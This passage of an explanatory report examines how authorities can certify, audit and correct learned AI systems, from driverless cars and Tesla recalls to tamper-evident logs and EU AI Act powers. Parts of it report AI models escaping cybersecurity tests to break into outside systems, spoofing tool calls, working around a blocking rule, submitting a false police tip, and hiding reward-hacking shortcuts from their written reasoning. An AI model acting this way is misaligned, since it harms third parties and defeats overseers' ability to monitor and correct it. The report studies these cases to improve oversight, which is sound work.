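The guarantee follows from counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below the cut-off, and when it does, the set contains the correct label. This holds however bad the network is, because a worse network produces a higher cut-off and larger sets, which make the truck drive slowly more often.

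The condition, called exchangeability, is that the 100 images were equally likely to arrive in any order. New lighting violates it, and so does the closed loop, because each speed the truck sets affects what its camera records next.

The 95% is also an average over all images. If 5% of them show kneeling workers, the sets could include the right label for everyone else and miss it for every kneeling worker. Engineers can calibrate separately for kneeling workers, but only if somebody has thought of them and collected enough examples. Stricter guarantees also need more data. To miss the right label at most once in 100,000 images, the method needs at least 99,999 calibration images, because with fewer it has to include every label every time.

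### Narrow approvals and a duty to stop

Defenders of certification by score can accept most of this and still argue that thresholds work if approval is narrow and temporary. The inspector could approve the truck for one layout, with fixed lighting and a top speed, so that tests resembling its use are easier to collect. The authority could keep its test cases secret and draw new ones for each version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, and for a learned system that has to include the weights.

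Saparning's certificates cover only a stated use and expire on a fixed date. Authorities can suspend them after a serious incident or when data show that performance has drifted. This can limit the damage if a threshold turns out to be wrong. If a fleet makes a million decisions a day and fails once in 1,000, the first failure comes after about a minute and a half on average. Requiring the operator to stop then would prevent nearly all of the day's 1,000 failures.

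The duty to stop the system after a failure helps only if somebody notices the failure and the first one is tolerable. A truck that hits a shelf sets off an alarm, but an applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system may never find out about the mistake. If the failure is a fatal collision, stopping the system afterwards protects other people but not those who were killed.

OpenAI says it now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever its language model Astra uses tools in the company's external service, although the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

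### Driverless cars

The strongest evidence of how a learned system performs in use comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024 and excluded motorways.

| | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
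|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 0 | 4,895 |

In those years, companies had to report even tiny bumps involving driverless cars, whereas human drivers often did not report theirs. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which accounts for part of the difference in injuries.

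Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and use a different method, which raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, almost the same as the 81% in the IIHS study. They also show 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about 3 compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. The two methods have different weaknesses, but both support the claim that these cars crash much less often than people do on the streets where they operate.

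The claim can be proved because human drivers crash fairly often, but 50 million miles were too few to prove it for deaths. Human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a record of zero is unsurprising. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one fatal crash every 17 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Showing a rate lower than the human one would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

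Waymo's software also changed during those years, so the figures are better evidence about how the company develops and releases its versions than about any one set of weights. They came too late to justify the first approval. Waymo says it uses a separate safety case to decide whether a version is ready for release, and later checks that process against the crash data.

Teoh and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for new cities or other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer "on a limited scale". Outsiders often cannot calculate crash rates for other companies, because American law requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. The researchers counted 50 crashes involving cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but could not work out a crash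 rate.

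## What a log can prove about a learned decision

Cruise's crash reports were hard to interpret without the number of miles its cars had driven. Similarly, an AI system's log can omit the fact that matters even if every entry is accurate. Suppose the warehouse truck drives past a worker at 2 metres per second, twice the limit, and the inspector receives its log. The inspector needs to know whether the entry for that moment is genuine, whether the log leaves anything out, whether the truck would do the same again in the same circumstances, and why it did it. Engineers can make an entry very hard to fake, but they are much less able to explain why the truck acted as it did.

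### Proving that nobody changed an entry

Anyone with permission to write to an ordinary log file can usually edit its existing entries too. A tamper-evident log reveals such edits, usually with a hash chain like the one in KNOX, where each entry's hash depends on both the entry and the previous hash.

In a toy version, the truck records its speed in centimetres per second. To get each new hash, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new speed and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

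| Entry | Speed | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 7 × 0 + 180 = 180 | 80 |
| 2 | 200 | 7 × 80 + 200 = 760 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 7 × 60 + 90 = 510 | 10 |

At the end of the shift, the truck sends the last hash, 10, to the inspector. The operator later changes the second speed to 95 to hide the breach. The second hash becomes 55, because 7 × 80 + 95 = 655, and the third becomes 75, because 7 × 55 + 90 = 475. The inspector still has 10, so the log no longer matches.

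This toy rule is easy to cheat. Changing the second speed to 100 gives 660, so the hash is still 60 and everything after it stays the same. A cryptographic hash makes it practically impossible to find such a change.

The inspector needs a separate copy because an operator who holds the only copy of the log can change an entry, recalculate every later hash and present a consistent chain. A digital signature doesn't prevent this if the operator also holds the signing key. If the truck sent its latest hash to the authority every hour, the operator would have at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected.

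Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank logs on four levels by how well they protect against tampering. At the lowest level, anyone can change entries without detection. At the second, the log is append-only, so entries cannot be deleted or reordered. Hash chains rank third, and signed records that outsiders can check without relying on the original system rank highest. Of the existing approaches to auditing AI agents that they reviewed, only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

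A genuine log entry can still be false. If the truck's speed sensor reads 90 when the truck is doing 200, the chain will protect the incorrect reading. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, points out that a validly signed statement may also omit relevant facts.

An agent's own account of its actions is particularly weak evidence. Kainan and Hershman cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The service that received a call is better able to confirm that it happened.

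### Events that leave no entry

If the truck had never recorded its second speed, the third entry would have followed directly from the first. Its hash would have been 50, because 7 × 80 + 90 = 650, and the chain would have passed every check. A hash chain can therefore reveal changes to recorded entries, but not that an entry was never recorded.

If the truck has to record its speed every second, a missing entry is easy to notice. But many logs contain only notable events, such as a person coming within 3 metres. These happen at irregular times, so a missing entry leaves no obvious gap. If the truck's network fails to detect a kneeling worker, there is no event to record. Logging under Article 12 of the EU AI Act has the same limit, because a system cannot automatically record a dangerous situation that it did not recognise as dangerous. To find the missed detection, the inspector would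 need a separate record, such as footage from a warehouse camera.

Logs of software agents have another kind of gap. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that a rule blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent did its job properly or found a way around the rule. The auditor also cannot tell whether a missing approval never happened or was not recorded. Markers at the start and end of every stage might settle that, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

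Under Kainan and Hershman's proposal, a program collects the logs of every AI session that contributed to a software change and signs a statement linking them to the change. The company's release system then rejects any change without a valid statement. This gives developers a strong reason to keep records, although the program can still sign an incomplete one, and the paper doesn't report how the design performs in operation. The method suits software because a release can wait for the check, whereas the truck can't stop ten times a second to have its records checked.

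### Whether the log has the right fields

Engineers usually design logs to help them find faults. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that an audit needs evidence designed for auditors, regulators and incident investigators. Relabelling an engineering log for compliance does not produce such evidence.

If an agent emails a customer list to an outside address, an ordinary log might contain the time and the address. In Tallam's design, a single record would also include the decision to allow the email, the chain of people and programs on whose authority the agent acted, and what the company's network, identity, device and data controls then did. This is meant to help investigators narrow down what happened even when some of the evidence is missing. In tests of the central decision program, Tallam could reconstruct the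 evidence in every trial, but the whole system has not yet been tested with live agents.

Nian and colleagues break the same requirement into five parts, which they call dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | What the auditor needs to know | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the system did | It records a database query but not its terms or the data returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances | It omits blocked attempts, retries and approvals |
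| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | It lacks a fact that the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the agent that acted but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Anyone with access could have edited it |

Policy checkability has the most direct consequence for a regulator. An auditor who applies a rule to a log can find that the system complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log is not enough to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is always the third if a fact the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry. They call the proof simple, but the point is easy to overlook in practice. An auditor with a log of a million speeds and no distances cannot establish a single breach of the warehouse rule. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to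 specify the log's fields at the same time.

The paper's method covers only rules that software can check, such as requiring approval before an agent uses a certain tool. It does not cover, for example, a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer. Under the paper's proposal, a system would be auditable if it reached a minimum score on every dimension, but the paper gives no figures for those minimums.

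### How existing agents compare

To find out how far public projects are from this standard, Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, two agents that write software. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a function that the agent could call accepted whatever the language model sent without checking it.

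These are security flaws, not faults in the logs. Nian and colleagues argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure whether anyone could reconstruct what the agents had done. Only 134 of the findings had the scanning tool's highest confidence rating.

Aegis, a runtime check for AI agents, also writes a signed, hash-chained record of each tool call. In reported tests over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added 8.3 milliseconds to the typical call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. A language model normally takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay. A truck that chooses a speed every 100 milliseconds has less time to spare, though it could write its log after acting instead of before.

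Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected, but it wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, Aegis could block all of them and still miss about 6% of real attacks.

If the logs of a document written by several agents are gone, an auditor can still estimate which agent wrote each part, provided a tracing method was in place beforehand. The method slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the key can later look for those shifts in the finished text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. It also recovered the order in which the agents had contributed, with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1.

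The method did much worse in a harder test that removed everything identifying the agents. It correctly named the responsible agent 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. An investigator could use that result as a lead, but could hardly blame anyone based on it. The method also cannot show whether an action broke a rule, and it cannot repair a log that someone has altered.

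All the tools in these three studies come from the same research group, and nobody has yet used them together to audit one working system from start to finish.

### Running the decision again

With a complete and genuine log, the inspector can try to replay the decision by running the system again on the recorded information and checking whether it produces the recorded output. Replaying a learned system's decision requires the same weights, inputs, random numbers and arithmetic.

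The operator must keep every version of the weights it has used, and the log must identify which version made each decision. A product name is not precise enough, because the supplier may change the model behind it. Kainan and Hershman's log format rightly distinguishes between the model that a program requested and the model that actually ran, but both fields are optional. The required fields do not include a hash of the weights or any random numbers, so a log can meet the format and still be impossible to replay. If the weights belong to a supplier that has withdrawn the model, the operator may be unable to run it.

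Inputs take up the most space. If the truck's camera takes ten pictures a second at 100 kilobytes each, running day and night produces about 86 gigabytes a day, or nearly 16 terabytes over the EU AI Act's minimum six months. The operator could store only a hash of each picture. The inspector could then confirm that a surviving picture is the original, but could not replay a decision whose picture is gone. Complete footage would also show every worker all day. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with the data protection duty to collect no more than necessary, but offer no worked-out solution. For an agent, the inputs include every document it retrieved and every web page it read, as it stood at the time.

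Language models normally choose their words partly by chance, so a replay can reach a different decision unless it uses the same random numbers. Suppose a model that handles loan applications gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" a probability of 0.4. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, approves the loan if the number is below 0.6, and otherwise refuses it. Programs calculate such numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so a replay can use the same numbers if the log contains the seed. Without the seed, a replay of an approval has a 40% chance of ending in a refusal.

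Differences between runs build up over a long task. If an agent makes 100 choices and each has a 98% chance of coming out the same way, all 100 repeat only about 13% of the time. Even with the same seed, rounding differences between processors can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the model then continues from a different text.

A matching replay is good evidence that the logged system produced the logged output. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the cause could be tampering, a missing seed or a different processor. In that case the inspector can run the system a thousand times on the same application and count the refusals. Finding that the model refuses this applicant 40% of the time, for example, may be more useful to an authority than reproducing one refusal exactly, although neither shows whether refusing was right.

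### What a network leaves behind instead of a reason

When written code makes a decision, the log can record which branch it took, but a network leaves only activations. For the small braking network that fails at 24.5 metres, a complete log of the failure would contain the outputs of the three inner functions, 0.5, 0 and 0. With so few numbers, a patient reader could work out the fault. A network that processes camera images produces millions of activations for each image, and storing them all would give the inspector a complete record of the calculation but no explanation of the decision.

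Replay is more helpful here, because the inspector can change one thing and run the decision again. If the truck slows down when the worker in the picture is standing but not when the same worker is kneeling, posture made the difference. If removing a career break from an application raises a recruitment system's score, the break had lowered it. Such comparisons can show what a decision depended on in a particular case, but they do not provide the general rule, and somebody has to think of the right change to try.

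### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a program can store that text. Kainan and Hershman's log format has an event type for it. Unlike activations, the text reads like an explanation, but a model produces it in the same way as its other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it includes what actually influenced the answer. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, most signs that the model had recognised a test were in its activations, not its text.

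Training can widen the gap. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without properly doing the task. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report:

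- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

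Google concludes that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Regulators should be careful about this too, because if an authority treated every improper thought in a log as a violation, developers would have a reason to train models not to write such thoughts. The log would then become less informative, while the behaviour stayed the same or got worse.

A model may also be able to leave things out when instructed to. CoTControl, a benchmark Cheng discusses, measures how well models can control the content of their written reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, scored higher than all the models available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark did not exist yet. Clean reasoning from a high-scoring model is weaker evidence because the model could have left something out, although the score doesn't show that it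 habitually does.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Even at the end of Google's run, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts were mentioned in its reasoning, and a monitor could have caught many of those. Investigators learn much more from reasoning that contains something incriminating, which they can compare with the logged actions, than from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

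### Logs that nobody read in time

A log can be genuine, complete and easy to interpret without preventing the action it records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. In one, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model opened a Philadelphia police website on 18 July and filled in a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder.

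WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and informed the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

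Once the police knew where to look, they found the submission in the website's own records, which independently confirmed Anthropic's account. They also found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which protected the investigation. The log had no effect for ten weeks.

Anthropic had also been slow to find more serious incidents. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. It dated the earliest to April. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

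Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read those 9.2 million. So for a large system, a learned model has to do most of the reading, and an authority that relies on the result needs to know how often that model misses something.

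The results of a search also depend on what it looks for. Anthropic published the results of this search on 9 September, almost three weeks before it discovered the police tip, which it considers far less severe than the break-ins.

Operators can shorten the delay by having software read each entry as it arrives and raise an alarm. If the software reads the entry before the action takes effect and can stop it, the log becomes part of a runtime check. A rule that held back every form addressed to a police force would have stopped the false tip, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand. After the incidents, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour.

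### Why logs are still worth requiring

Tallam cites Saltzer and Schroeder's old principle of computer security that a system which cannot prevent a breach should at least record it reliably. The Philadelphia case supports this, because the police did not know that a machine had written to them and would probably never have found out without Anthropic's records. An auditor with 10,000 logged decisions can also discover that a recruitment system marks down applicants for career breaks, which no single rejected applicant could discover.

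Logs also help establish who was responsible. In all four break-ins, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. From the victims' records alone, the incidents might have looked like deliberate attacks by Anthropic or entirely like the model's own doing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributes the incidents it knew of by August to a failure of its operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This attribution is less exact than naming a faulty line of code, but it separates the problems Anthropic has to fix in its procedures from those it has to fix in training.

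Keeping a log may make the people who run a network with fixed weights more careful, but only if they expect someone to read it. It won't change how the network drives. A warehouse manager who wants to switch off the runtime check before a busy weekend has a reason not to if the log will record the time and the manager's name, and if the authority already holds the latest hash. Kainan and Hershman's statements must name an accountable owner for every process, although naming a human reviewer is optional.

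The records can also help correct the system. If the truck's log includes the pictures from every near miss, the manufacturer can find the pictures of kneeling workers that its training data lacked, add them and retrain the network. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, and it has changed its containment, its monitoring and its rules for outside evaluators. Retraining can also damage behaviour that was fine before. To check for this, the manufacturer can run the new weights on pictures logged on ordinary days and see where the truck now chooses a different speed.

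## What an authority can order when a learned system breaks a rule

Suppose the log shows that the warehouse truck passed a worker at twice the permitted speed. The authority must then order something that makes a repeat less likely. If the truck's software is hand-written, the authority can tell the manufacturer to change the code that caused the breach. Tesla has dealt with cars driving past stop signs without stopping, first when explicit conditions in the software controlled the manoeuvre and later when a trained network did.

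### A function that Tesla could switch off

In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" to the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the exact conditions. The car would go through a junction without stopping only if:

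1. the function was enabled in the FSD settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop;
3. it was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour);
4. it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
6. visibility was sufficient;
7. every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

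If any condition failed, the car was to stop completely. Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day. An over-the-air software update disabled the function in the 53,822 recalled cars, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the function.

The remedy was easy because the program already behaved lawfully by default. Switching the function off had the same effect as making the first condition permanently false. An inspector could test the change by driving up to a quiet junction where the other six conditions held.

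After the earlier recall, FSD could still enter junctions with stop signs without stopping completely, which was one reason Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in February 2023. Removing the permission to roll through stop signs had not guaranteed that the rest of the software would always stop the car.

### The same manoeuvre in a trained network

Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". A network trained on video of human driving had replaced that code, and version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs.

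At one junction, the car slowed down at the stop sign but drove over the painted line without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of human drivers stop at such signs. The network had copied the rolling stops that were the norm in its training data, so there was no rolling-stop function to disable.

Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. One way to train it that way is to change the mix of examples. At Elluswamy's rate, 10,000 recorded approaches would include 50 full stops and 9,950 rolling ones. To make full stops half of the examples, engineers could count each full stop 199 times or discard 9,900 of the rolling ones. But the discarded recordings may show how drivers give way to cyclists, so discarding them could make the car worse at that. Engineers would still have to test the car to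 find out how often it stops.

### Where the traffic investigation stands

NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. The two most common types were driving through red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. In six reports, a car entered a junction against a red light and crashed, in at least some cases after stopping completely.

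Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since "taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but the agency does not describe the action. If Tesla corrected the map of that junction, the network may still misread similar traffic lights elsewhere, whereas retraining the network may have improved it at other junctions too. An inspector could check whether the correction works elsewhere by testing similar junctions that Tesla had not used in preparing it.

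By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for much of what an investigator would need to tell a local correction from a general one, including the map version at the site of each incident and how the software resolves conflicts between the map and the cameras. For each crash, Tesla had to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the system perceived and planned, and the information it gave the driver. Tesla also had to list its modifications, give evidence of any reduction in violations, and explain why if it did not intend to file a recall.

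Tesla took months to answer. According to NHTSA (2026), Tesla reported in January that 8,313 records still needed manual review, because searches for words describing traffic violations returned many unrelated items. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for the questions on tests and modifications from 19 January to 13 April. NHTSA later gave Tesla until 17 April to finish the crash timelines. The agency does not appear to have closed the investigation or moved it to the next stage since then.

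Tesla faces a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it refuses to answer fully, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single continuing violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum. A company may hand over its records to avoid the fine, but it cannot provide an explanation it does not have.

### What each order achieves

An authority that cannot order the deletion of a faulty line still has several other remedies.

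| Order | What it changes | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Add a runtime check | Which of the network's actions take effect | Whether the check has the right facts and covers every route |
| Retrain and retest | The learned policy | How often the new version breaks the rule, and what else changed |
| Restrict the use | The situations the system meets | Whether the system stays within the restriction |
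| Withdraw the system | Whether anyone can use it | Whether whatever replaces it is safer |
| Delete the model | Whether the company still has those weights | Whether copies exist, and whether a successor will behave the same way |

A runtime check is the closest substitute for changing a line of code, because the authority can read the added rule. Such a rule might prevent the breach alleged in a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis, which is speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four alleged incidents, none of them a crash, and estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. The agency has until around 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). A written speed cap needs only a map and a clock if the limit applies at fixed hours,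 but if the limit applies when a sign flashes, the cap depends on a neural network that recognises the sign.

Restrictions can have the same weakness. An authority could ban a car from driving itself in fog, but the car would have to detect the fog. A ban on self-driving at night or on certain roads is easier to enforce, although it also rules out many situations the car would have handled well. The inspector could ban the truck from aisles where people kneel to load low shelves, without needing to know why the network misses kneeling people.

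An authority needs to understand even less about the cause to order a withdrawal. In October 2023, California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, the taxi company owned by General Motors. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department did not have to identify a fault in Cruise's software. But withdrawal also removes whatever the system did better than its replacement. Given Waymo's safety record, crashes would probably rise if a city withdrew the company's cars and people drove the same journeys instead.

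### Retraining and the evidence that it worked

An order to retrain leaves the manufacturer to choose the method, so the authority has to specify the result. Showing that a new version has improved takes far fewer tests than showing that it is good enough. Suppose the old version ran the red light in 5% of tests at one kind of junction, and the new one passes 100 tests in a row. If nothing had changed, the chance of that result would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. The authority can be confident that the retraining helped, but 100 clean tests are far too few to establish a failure rate below 0.1%.

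The order should also cover behaviour that was already acceptable. If a manufacturer only has to show that its truck now slows down for kneeling workers, it could pass by making the truck brake for every low object. That might keep the workers safe but cause collisions with vehicles behind the truck. The authority can require the manufacturer to repeat the earlier tests as well as run new ones for the fault.

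The EU AI Act already provides for one kind of retraining order. Under Annex VII, if a system fails a notified body's assessment because of the data used to train it, the provider must retrain it before applying again, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. The provider then knows what to correct, even though nobody can point to a faulty weight. This rule is less helpful if the data were good and training still produced the wrong behaviour.

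### Safeguards that companies added

Tesla's response to crashes in poor visibility shows how little an added safeguard may cover. FSD relies on cameras, and a separate system is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them and warn the driver. Tesla reported a fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA opened an investigation that October.

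NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports Tesla's own analysis, which found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes under investigation if the cars had had it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three crashes, and on the same analysis it would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA also did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not tell from later crashes whether the update worked.

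NHTSA moved this investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes that stage as the last before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, and says the investigation covers roughly 3.2 million cars. In July, NHTSA demanded the communications and test records behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document from Tesla, which had removed radar from its cars in 2021. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed its impaired-camera warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the sound. These questions concern choices people made about sensors and warnings, and investigators can answer them from the records even if nobody can explain the network.

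Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is a clearer example of a company answering regulators with a filter. In January 2026, after authorities in several countries objected to sexualised pictures of real people, X said it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tried the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. Grok still produced sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, including some where they had said that the person did not consent. The measures seem to have had more effect on Grok's public account, where such pictures had become much rarer.

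In its 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the European Union banned AI systems intended to produce such material. It also banned systems where the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it. The recital suggests filtering requests and outputs, cleaning the training data, and training the model to refuse. The provider's measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the material, even when users try foreseeable workarounds. The provider must also take reasonable corrective measures when someone reports such a workaround.

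This test suits learned systems because it measures a safeguard's results. An authority can request the forbidden picture a thousand times by every available route and count how often the system produces it, without having to determine whether the filter or the weights failed. But the amendments do not specify how small the remaining share must be to count as "sufficiently" reduced. That threshold matters because a filter that fails once in 10,000 attempts could still let through many forbidden pictures on a service with millions of users.

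### Deleting the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and required companies to destroy models. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, over the use of customers' pictures for facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those pictures, as well as data it had kept without permission. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had unlawfully collected from children.

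In both cases, the FTC objected to how the companies had obtained or used the data. If a company could keep the model after deleting the data, it would keep much of the benefit of breaking the law. Deleting the model too removes that benefit, even if the model works perfectly. It also avoids the need to find and erase one child's contribution to millions of weights, which nobody can do reliably.

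The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also concerned how a system behaved. Its facial recognition had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and staff had followed or searched some of them. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the pictures it had collected and the algorithms developed from them. The ban probably mattered more to customers than the deletion, because if Rite Aid had replaced the deleted model with one that had the same error rate, staff would have kept following or searching innocent people.

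Deletion is also hard to verify, since a hash identifies only exact copies of the weights. Before deleting a model, a company could train a second one to imitate it, much as VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a network. An authority would have to order the company to delete such successors too, and would rely mainly on the company's own records to identify them. The FTC's deletion orders came from settlements, so no court had to decide in those cases whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that objected.

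### What European authorities can examine and order

Under Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can get a system's source code only through a reasoned request. They must need the code to assess whether the system complies, and they must already have exhausted testing and checks based on the provider's documents and data, or found them insufficient.

This order of steps may delay the most useful evidence about hand-written software, but it makes more sense for a learned system because tests reveal more about its behaviour than the code that loads the weights does. In Liu and Yang's experiments with small medical networks, predictions were as useful as the weights.

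Article 74(13) may not cover weights, because a file of trained numbers isn't source code in the ordinary sense. An authority could instead rely on the EU's general law on product inspections, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which lets authorities demand technical data and access to embedded software where they need it to assess compliance. Annex VII of the AI Act explicitly gives notified bodies access to "the training and trained models", including relevant parameters. But they too must first exhaust other reasonable means, and providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance without a notified body.

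An authority's power to order changes is broader than its power to inspect a system's internals. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system in breach can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Retraining a large network and running thousands of tests may take longer than that, so a provider may have to restrict or withdraw the system in the meantime. Article 82 lets the authority act against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. This is particularly useful when a system has passed all its tests and then fails in a situation that nobody tested.

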